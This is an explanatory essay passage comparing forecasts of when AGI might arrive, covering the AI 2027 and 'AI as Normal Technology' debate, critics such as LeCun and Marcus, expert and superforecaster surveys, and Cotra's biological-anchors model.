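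Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen answered this point in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote with Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini and published in Asterisk in November 2025. The three agree that AI will behave like a normal technology at first, but they expect it to become "strong AGI", which can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. Workers displaced from one task by strong AGI would look for another, but the AI would be better at that one too.

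Narayanan and Kapoor signed a statement that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all". Their claim that AGI is not a milestone therefore applies to systems like o3, which meet some looser definitions of AGI, but not to the kind of AI that *AI 2027* warns about. Their case against radical change in the near term depends on strong AGI being a long way off.

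Proponents of the normal-technology view don't expect a company to build strong AGI in the lab by making language models larger, because they think AI will need to learn from experience in the real world, which takes time. The joint statement also records their expectation that humans will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. If those include desk jobs, their view probably implies a later date for AGI than 2050, the median expert's forecast in the LEAP survey, though the definitions differ. So although they present their view as one about diffusion, it also includes a long timeline.

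### Learning on the job

The case for that long timeline depends on how AI learns practical skills. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because developers had to put cars on the road to find out what went wrong and then improve them. Narayanan thinks other kinds of AI will develop the same way now that developers have used up most of what AI can learn from the internet. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says AI can learn to handle unusual cases but will often have to do so "within real organizations doing real tasks".

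Cotra answers that skills may transfer. AI might learn planning and error-checking in areas with plentiful data, such as programming, and then need much less practice at booking travel or running an office. If skills transfer well, Narayanan's speed limit could largely disappear.

The evidence so far is mixed. As Narayanan's argument predicts, models are strongest in programming and mathematics, which they can practise without joining any organisation. But METR also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, which suggests that some skill transfers or that companies have found ways to train it directly.

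In the joint statement, both camps thought it possible that AI would outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but neither would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris. The *AI 2027* camp thinks companies will plausibly fix such failures within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. In late 2025, the median dates for strong AGI within the *AI 2027* camp were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

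Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029, which already looks too cautious. In October 2026, OpenAI released a broad range of new mathematical results produced by an internal model. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis among several discoveries that AI helped make within ten days of November, although it notes that human researchers still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. More than two years before the forecast date, AI has come much closer to independent discovery than either camp expected, though a strict reader could say that these results don't qualify.

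### A ceiling on ability

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can go far beyond humans at most tasks, and they regard the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent. Computation gives machines an enormous advantage in chess, but Narayanan thinks most work is different. Medical research, for example, is limited by existing knowledge, and faster thinking can't replace experiments that nobody has run.

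Narayanan and Kapoor add two predictions to this argument. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading others to act against their own interests. In forecasting, they think good teams are already close to the smallest error possible with the available information.

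Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution did not select humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had always counted data, training and tools as part of human ability, and that better AI will improve those tools too.

Their answer makes the comparison harder for AI to win, since every advance in AI can also help the human team. It also makes the prediction less relevant to AGI. A company could replace workers with an AI that performs equally well, costs less and runs in thousands of copies, even if that AI doesn't forecast better than the best assisted team. So if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the ceiling, that is a good reason to doubt superintelligence but a much weaker reason to doubt AGI. The forecasting prediction is easy to score, and a result may come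 soon, because Bastani and colleagues found that language models were closing the gap with superforecasters.

### The exception for self-improvement

In *AI 2027*, a superhuman AI programmer leads to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted this in 2025 for two reasons. AI research has bottlenecks that more AI labour may not remove, such as the cost of computing power, the need for real-world data and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. And even if research did speed up without limit, people would still turn its results into products and adopt them at human speed.

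In their September 2025 guide, they wrote that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't overcome obstacles outside the system. They also thought the field was nowhere close to it. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement.

By July 2026 the exception, previously in a footnote, was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote for the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. Narayanan said the possibility deserved to be taken seriously, but was "not particularly losing sleep over it", arguing that no milestone in a company's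 lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan expects jobs to change radically and people to gain most by building skills that complement AI.

This is a change of emphasis, since Narayanan and Kapoor had always allowed that they might be wrong. But it limits how confident anyone can be in the framework. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that self-improvement will cause a sharp break within ten years can't be more than 70% confident that the framework will hold throughout that period.

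The roughly twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic doesn't settle whether the exception applies. The joint statement allows for some acceleration before strong AGI, on the grounds that when AI automates one part of research, another part holds up the rest, so progress speeds up "but not dramatically so". A twofold increase arguably fits that description. If the rate doubled again and no bottleneck appeared, it would be much harder to call the change normal.

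Narayanan and Kapoor see little middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, because the two rest on different accounts of how technology causes social change. They think mixing the two may produce a view that contradicts itself. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong. For the same reason, they decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045. The *AI 2027* writers consider that a defect, while Narayanan and Kapoor think such detail makes sense only to people who already believe it is foreseeable.

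They are right that a blended story may be incoherent, but a forecaster doesn't have to choose between the two. Someone can give a 35% chance to a future like *AI 2027* and a 65% chance to one like theirs without contradiction, just as a doctor can be unsure which of two illnesses a patient has. Much of the middle ground in this dispute is uncertainty of this kind. Several people from the two camps also spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and found none.

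### What current methods may lack

LeCun objects to the technology itself. He helped to invent the neural networks that computers use to recognise images, spent 12 years at Meta as chief AI scientist, and then left to found the company AMI. In Paris in July, he argued that large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI has reportedly raised $1 billion to build an alternative, so LeCun has a financial interest in his forecast, much as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have in theirs.

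The alternative is a "world model", a system that learns how physical things behave and predicts what will happen if it acts. LeCun argued for world models again in Seoul in October, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that can do a job without training for it. LeCun explains that language models learn to predict sequences, which works very well for programming and mathematics because they are predictable enough, but most of what happens in the physical world is far harder to predict.

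The results of 2026 don't refute this version of the objection, because LeCun already grants that language models excel at mathematics and code. How much it should change a forecast depends on the milestone. If LeCun is right, HLMI and full automation of labour will require a new approach, because they include physical work. The automated coder needs only software engineering, which LeCun thinks language models are good at, so someone can agree with him about robots and still expect the automated coder by 2030.

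François Chollet, another AI researcher, focuses on learning. He created ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that measure how well a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Narayanan and Kapoor described a related gap in 2025, writing that a system like o3 can't gain a lasting skill from experience unless its developer trains it again. Human employees gain such skills every week. Both camps in the joint statement thought AI might outscore the best humans on all three versions of ARC-AGI by 2027 or 2028, but Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't take that as proof that the gap had closed, because they doubt that such tests measure what their names suggest.

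Marcus has a longer record of predictions to judge. His 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" proved a poor guide to what neural networks could go on to do. No AI could solve research problems in mathematics that year, but in 2026 AI solved some of the most famous ones. Marcus has done better against the boldest forecasts. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against it, and the date passed without such an AI. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, offered another million-dollar bet after Musk predicted superhuman AI at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus still sees many things that people can do and machines can't, such as reliably not making things up or writing a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

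Marcus now mostly questions what the new results mean. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the mathematical results OpenAI released in October could be a real step toward AGI or a clever use of a field in which software can check every proof. OpenAI had disclosed neither its method nor its failure rate, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the method would work on anything else. The complaint is fair, and the concentration of recent progress in programming and mathematics supports it.

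In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing". But Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided Claude for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. He argues that AGI would not have needed the mathematician's help.

That is a good argument against the claim that AGI is already here, but few near-term forecasters claim this. It is much weaker evidence about 2029, because AI may be coming to need less expert guidance. VentureBeat reports that a 16-year-old high-school student solved several combinatorial conjectures in November with AI software running from her laptop. These were much smaller problems than the Riemann hypothesis, but a few years earlier solving them would have needed a trained mathematician.

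The writer Cal Newport makes the same mistake of using a claim about the present to argue about the future. His *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* states that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon agree that the companies can't create it now. To justify a lower estimate of the chance that they soon will, a critic has to show that something essential is missing and that researchers will take a long time to find it. LeCun is betting $1 billion that researchers can find it. Todd's history of the field suggests that new methods have appeared every year or two.

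An example shows how far the objection can lower a forecast. Suppose a reader is 70% sure that current methods lack something essential. If they do, the reader gives AGI a 10% chance within five years, because somebody may find the missing part. If they don't, the reader gives it a 60% chance. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 25%. A forecaster who had assumed that nothing was missing should lower their estimate from 60% to 25%, but a reader who largely agrees with LeCun still can't rule out AGI within five years.

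*AI 2027* allows another reply. If language models can automate AI research, AI can look for whatever abilities they lack. This works only if good research doesn't require the missing ability. METR's researchers found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, which suggests that the models may still lack the judgment to choose a good research direction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI researchers might be worse than other scientists at finding new paradigms, and an AI that learned from their work could have the same weakness.

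### Accepting the direction but doubting the speed

Williams tries to separate "responsible" scepticism from weaker forms. A responsible sceptic doesn't dismiss language models as fancy autocomplete, deny that AI can do things it already does, confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities have some mysterious basis that no machine could share. Williams counts Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the responsible sceptics.

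The remaining dispute is about speed and scale. Responsible sceptics expect AI to improve itself more slowly than the near-term view predicts, the resulting systems to be more uneven and less powerful, and the world to take longer to change. They argue partly that extraordinary events are rare, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs very strong evidence. But Williams knows of no decisive sceptical argument, and thinks the strongest ones do not cast doubt on the direction of change.

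This is a large concession for anyone who hoped that advanced AI was impossible, because Williams barely changes the probability that AI will reach this capability. Williams concedes much less about the date. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research in 2070 agrees with Kokotajlo about the direction but disagrees about nearly everything people want a forecast for.

Doubts about speed weaken a forecast most when it needs several things to happen quickly in a row. The view that Williams criticises goes from automated AI research to superintelligence and then to a transformed world. The whole sequence can be unlikely even if every step is more likely than not. If each step has a 60% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

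People who expect advanced AI soon can answer that the later steps are much more likely than the first. If AI takes over AI research, they think superintelligence will very probably follow and would find ways around slow institutions. If the first step has a 60% chance and each later step has a 90% chance, the probability of the whole sequence is 49%. The difference between 22% and 49% therefore comes entirely from the probabilities assigned to what would happen after AI had automated the research, which nobody has yet observed.

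Both figures are also well short of certainty, as are many forecasts from people who expect advanced AI soon. Todd puts the chance of transformative effects within the next few years at about 40%. A responsible sceptic could arrive at a number not far below that, and would disagree much more with Musk than with Todd.

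## What surveyed researchers and superforecasters expect

Unlike Kokotajlo, Narayanan and LeCun, most AI researchers haven't argued for their views in public, so surveys are the best way to find out what they expect. They typically take the middle view that advanced AI will probably arrive this century, but that the date is very uncertain.

Two repeated surveys provide most of the evidence. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has far fewer AI researchers, but it also includes superforecasters and members of the public, and the institute questions the same people repeatedly.

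### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 authors from five conferences and a journal, offered them $50 each, and got 2,778 responses. To keep the survey short, it put most questions to random subsets of respondents, so 1,714 people gave forecasts for HLMI and 774 for full automation of labour (FAOL).

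| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date hardly moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate 2019 survey in which machine-learning researchers also gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. Then, between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during that period. AI Impacts had also started inviting authors from four more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that these authors held similar opinions to those from the original two.

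The researchers changed their minds much less about particular tasks. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and finding security flaws in software. On average, the expected dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of them moved later. Some difference from HLMI makes sense, because faster progress shifts distant dates more than near ones. But the expected wait for HLMI had fallen by about a third, and the same cut would have moved a task expected in six years two years earlier. The researchers seem to have revised their general impression of how close human-level AI was more than their detailed picture of how it would arrive.

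An earlier survey had produced a forecast similar to the even chance by 2047. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report that the experts they surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Their survey used the older definition of HLMI, which is easier to meet because it covers only most professions.

Sarma and colleagues consider it an open question whether researchers moved their forecast to 2047 because of the evidence or because people have a habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. The 2023 forecast fits that habit, since 2047 was then 24 years away, but the earlier ESPAI results don't. The expected wait was 45 years in 2016 and 37 years in the preliminary results that Grace (2022) reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, both much longer than the habit would predict.

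*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on its 2024 survey, summarizes the respondents' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that their dates moved earlier again. Respondents in 2023 had seen GPT-4 but not the later coding agents or mathematical discoveries, so the 2023 survey's date of 2047 is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

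### The LEAP panel

LEAP's experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median answers put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. The superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, and their median year was slightly earlier, 2047.

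Multiplying each of the experts' probabilities by 80% gives rough overall chances:

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 0.8 × 100% = 80% |

The remaining 20% is the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never.

This calculation would be exact for one person, but the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Suppose a panel has three members. Ana gives a 95% chance of AGI this century, but only a 20% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes this century. Ben answers 80% and 50%. Carla thinks AGI will come soon or not at all, and answers 20% and 90%. Their overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 19%, 40% and 18%, so the median is 19%. Multiplying the median answers, 80% and 50%, gives 40%, more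 than twice as high. With other answers, multiplying the medians can give a figure that is too low.

The LEAP and ESPAI results are also hard to reconcile. AGI as LEAP defines it should come before HLMI, because it needs no physical skills and can cost more than human labour. Yet LEAP's experts give it a 50% chance of arriving by the later 2050s (on the rough calculation above), while ESPAI's researchers give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. LEAP's definition also requires the AGI to be on sale, which could delay it a little. The rest of the difference probably comes from who answered and how the surveys worded their questions.

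Many LEAP experts expect AI to transform society before AGI arrives. The institute asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which includes the rise of humans. These add up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, compared with only about a 20% chance that AGI will exist by then. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, so a typical LEAP expert may be closer to them than the label "middle view" suggests.

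The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The rise therefore shows that some of them changed their minds, whereas a rise between two ESPAI surveys could partly reflect a change in who replied.

### How wording changes the answers

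AI Impacts asks when AI will reach a milestone in two ways. It gives half of its respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asks how many years it will be until the milestone is that likely. It gives the other half a number of years and asks how likely the milestone is by then. If people had settled beliefs, both groups' answers would imply the same probability for each date.

Researchers' forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and others for the probability that it would arrive by a given year. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, 17 years after the survey, and the second group's put it at 2057, 34 years after. The headline date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

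The raw answers that Adamczewski published show the same effect. When AI Impacts asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years. When it asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and the median reached 50% only for the question about 40 years. It isn't clear which way of asking comes closer to what respondents believe, if they have a firm belief at all.

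The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labour is even larger, at more than 60 years in every survey for which AI Impacts has published both. The questions differed in ways that might matter. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about full automation first had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This may have drawn their attention to the jobs that are hardest to automate.

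Whether researchers hold the middle view depends on the milestone. They think HLMI will probably be feasible this century, but full automation of labour probably will not be. Readers rarely hear about the later date for full automation. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the date for HLMI, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither.

The institute that runs LEAP initially misreported one of the survey's best-known results as a probability. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the scenario of rapid progress by the end of 2030, which the institute described as a 23% chance of that scenario. A comment on the institute's launch post credits the blogger titotal with a full explanation of the mistake.

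The same answer could reflect different beliefs. Suppose a panellist thinks that 90% of colleagues will choose the rapid scenario if it comes true and that 10% will choose it even if it doesn't. If this panellist expects 23% of colleagues to choose it, the implied probability of the scenario is about 16%, because 0.16 × 90% + 0.84 × 10% is roughly 23%. Another panellist might think that only 60% of colleagues would choose the scenario if it came true, and that none would otherwise. For that person, the same 23% implies a probability of about 38%.

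The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake by asking directly for a probability. But panellists still have to guess how their colleagues will judge future systems. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, followed by a decade of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050.

Other surveys cover methods instead of dates. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, which included a survey of 475 people. About 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Critics of near-term forecasts often cite this result, but it doesn't give a date. Someone could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI by 2032 because they think researchers will find new methods. The meaning of "current approaches" is also unclear. Reinforcement learning now plays a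 much larger part in training, so a respondent might have counted today's systems as scaled-up versions of the old ones or as something new.

### Turning many answers into one date

A survey's headline forecast can't be a simple average of the answers, because a few people think full automation of labour is impossibly far away and give enormous numbers. The mean answer for how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, although the median was 70.

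AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's answers, then averages the curves' probabilities for each year. Some of the curves fit poorly. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but their fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that match every answer exactly, but this hardly changed the combined result.

Using the median probability for each year instead of the mean matters much more. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 2%, 5% and 80%. The mean of their estimates is 29% and the median is 5%. The mean is a reasonable summary for someone who thinks any of the three could be right, but the median better describes the typical researcher. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

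How the answers are combined affects how much support the surveys give to the near-term view. On AI Impacts' method, the researchers in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2031. Those are substantial probabilities, but much of them comes from a minority who are confident that HLMI will arrive soon. Adamczewski used medians and also gave the HLMI and full-automation answers equal weight, reasoning that the two questions cover nearly the same thing. This combined forecast reaches 20% only in 2048, then 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

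A single curve can't show how much the researchers disagree. About a quarter of them put the chance that machines would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Many gave full automation of labour by 2100 a probability close to zero, while many others gave it a probability close to 100%.

News reports can make this disagreement look like consensus. The narrow band that AI Impacts publishes around its average curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average. Surveying more people would narrow the band, even if they disagreed just as much. Adamczewski found that a band wide enough to cover 95% of the individual forecasts would fill almost the entire graph.

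### Who answers

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part in its survey. One reader argued in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) that researchers who weren't worried about AI might have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. This objection is mainly about the survey's questions on human extinction, which Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised, but it could apply to the forecast dates for advanced AI too.

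In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace replied that a response rate of 15% is fairly normal for such a large survey, and that the rate for a similar survey of AI researchers was only 4%. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few left when they saw what the survey was about. Researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk of extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else.

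These are good answers to the charge that worried researchers produced the results on extinction, but they are less useful for defending the results on dates. The invitation hid the questions about risk but revealed that the survey was about AI's future. Researchers who think talk of human-level AI is silly had a reason to delete the invitation, and they would probably have given late dates.

With a 15% response rate, even a modest difference between respondents and non-respondents would matter. Suppose respondents give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but the people who didn't reply would have given it 35% on average. The average for the whole group would then be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 35%, or about 37%.

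The one relevant comparison that Grace gives suggests a bias toward later dates instead. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and those who did expected HLMI earlier. If they had responded at the same rate as everyone else, the combined date would have been somewhat earlier. The survey could therefore be biased in either direction, and nobody has measured by how much.

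Surveying a different population can change the results far more. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

### Considered forecasts or quick reactions

ESPAI takes about a quarter of an hour and covers many other topics, so respondents have perhaps a minute or two to forecast human-level AI. Their answers look like quick estimates, because the medians are round numbers that someone who had worked through a model of AI progress would be unlikely to get. In 2016, the median respondent gave full automation of labour a 10% chance within 50 years, a 50% chance within 100 and a 90% chance within 200, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2023, the corresponding medians for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years.

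Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans at every profession two years after HLMI. The median answer was 10%. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this absurd, because machines that can do every task better than people would already be vastly better at work in general. A respondent could reply that HLMI requires machines to be only slightly better at the hardest tasks, but such machines could also do AI research better and more cheaply than humans. It is odd to be 90% sure that two years of such research would not make AI vastly better at every profession.

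Grace accepts much of this criticism. She describes the predictions as inconsistent and unreliable, and thinks people should treat them as rough estimates. But she argues that governments have to rely on some guess about the future whatever they do, and that guesses from thousands of well-informed people are often better than decision-makers' unstated guesses. This is a fair defence of running the survey, but not a reason to prefer 2047 to 2040 or 2060.

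LEAP ought to produce more careful forecasts because its panellists explain their reasoning and return to the subject every month, and the superforecasters among them have been accurate on other topics. Experts and superforecasters agree closely on AGI, but both groups may be making the same mistakes. Both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in an earlier study, which the institute describes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

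Two of LEAP's 2026 questions show whether the panel's short-range and longer-range forecasts are consistent. Both concern METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened in April, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend.

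The median expert also gave an even chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings, or about 29 months per doubling from the end of 2026 to the start of 2030. The experts' median answers therefore imply that progress will continue on trend for eight months and then slow to a quarter of that rate. At the old rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

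Panellists seem to have used the trend for the forecast that was months away and general caution for the one that was years away. Some may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips, but Todd doesn't expect limits on chips and money to take effect until about 2028 to 2032, so they can't easily explain a sharp slowdown in 2027. If panellists did rely on caution, their AGI forecasts probably depend on it even more, because AGI is much further off and much harder to define.

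## How forecasting models turn trends into dates

A survey respondent can give a date without explaining it, but anyone who builds a forecasting model has to write the assumptions down. The modeller usually picks something measurable, such as the computation used to train AI, estimates how much of it advanced AI would need, and projects how fast it will grow. At a steady rate of growth, the wait is:

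years = log(amount needed ÷ amount today) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

If AI needs a million times as much computation as it has now, and computation grows tenfold a year, the wait is six years. If it actually needs ten million times as much, the wait is only one year longer. But if the millionfold estimate is right and computation grows threefold a year instead of tenfold, the wait more than doubles, to nearly 13 years. Most of the error in the best-known model of the early 2020s came from a wrong growth rate.

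### Cotra's biological anchors

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that in 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher there, when human-level AI would arrive. Others had already tried to answer this by comparing computers with brains. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's processing speed to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. To forecast transformative AI, Cotra instead asked how much computation it would take to train a model that could do what a brain does.

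The calculation had four inputs:

1. **The requirement.** Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Some started from the human brain and varied how far ahead an AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. The most extreme counted all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the whole of evolution. She took a weighted average and kept 10% of the weight for the possibility that every anchor was too low.
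2. **Spending.** She projected how much companies would pay to train their largest models.
3. **Hardware prices.** She projected how much computation each dollar would buy.
4. **Algorithms.** She projected how quickly researchers would find ways to get the same ability from less computation.

The last three inputs together determine how fast effective computation grows. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the probability that companies could afford the required computation by that year. Cotra's median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, and wrote that the change came mostly "from thinking about things more and talking about them with people", not from events.

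In 2026 Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, reviewed the model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He found that Cotra had predicted spending and hardware prices well, and so had foreseen the enormous data centres of the next few years. Her worst error was in the fourth input, algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by 30% a year. It improved by about 200% a year, which is a tripling. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she forecast that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold.

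Alexander describes the distance that AI had to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold increase. The table gives a rough calculation of how long that takes at different steady rates.

| Yearly growth in effective computation | Time to grow a trillionfold | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as Cotra expected | 21.6 years | About 2042 |
| 8.3-fold, correcting only the algorithms | 13.1 years | About 2033 |
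| 10.7-fold, correcting everything | 11.7 years | About 2032 |

Correcting one input makes the date more than eight years earlier. Cotra's own median was later than any of these dates because her model was more complicated than this calculation, which assumes a steady rate and a single requirement. But updating a fuller model gives a similar shift. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth figures into Davidson's version and got 2030.

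Cotra got the figure for algorithms mainly from one study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, halved every 16 months. She suspected that progress on such a narrow task was faster than progress toward transformative AI would be, so she assumed a slower improvement of 30% a year, which halves the computation about every 32 months. Efficiency then tripled each year, halving the computation every seven or eight months. Later research found that efficiency improves much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the savings, than on the hardest ones. Cotra had therefore adjusted the rate in the wrong direction, though the study's own figure would also have been far too slow. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

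The strange-looking anchors did less harm. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so the result barely changes if only the most plausible anchor is kept, a human brain that plans over hours or days. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this, on the grounds that estimating the requirement is the hard part and Cotra got it seriously wrong. The arithmetic supports Alexander unless the error was enormous, because at 10.7-fold growth a year, a requirement 1,000 times too high delays the date by about three years.

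Alexander's review is limited because transformative AI hasn't arrived. He can check Cotra's inputs against data, but he can check her date only against current forecasts. If transformative AI arrives in 2050, her median will have been right, though partly by luck. A better-supported criticism is that her range was too narrow. The model gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by today's typical median date, partly because it treated growth rates as known numbers, a problem Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out in 2022. If Cotra had allowed for growth rates anywhere between 30% and 200% a year, her range would have included much earlier dates.

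A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had largely settled Cotra's answer in advance. If she had started with a faster rate of algorithmic progress, the commenter argued, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, because only one suitable study existed. The commenter answered that her 2022 revision made about five changes that brought the date forward, and none of them simply raised that rate, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date all along. Nobody can prove or disprove this theory, but it applies to any model with several inputs that the modeller has to guess, including models that give early dates.

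### The model behind *AI 2027*

By 2025 forecasters could set the requirement by extrapolating from what AI systems could already do, instead of asking how much computation a brain uses. One of the two models behind *AI 2027* started from METR's 80% time horizon, which was then 15 minutes, and assumed that it was doubling every 4.5 months. The forecasters then guessed what time horizon would make an AI a "superhuman coder". This is a harder milestone than the automated coder, because one such AI has to be as productive as a company would be if every programmer matched its best one, worked 30 times as fast, and was copied 30 times.

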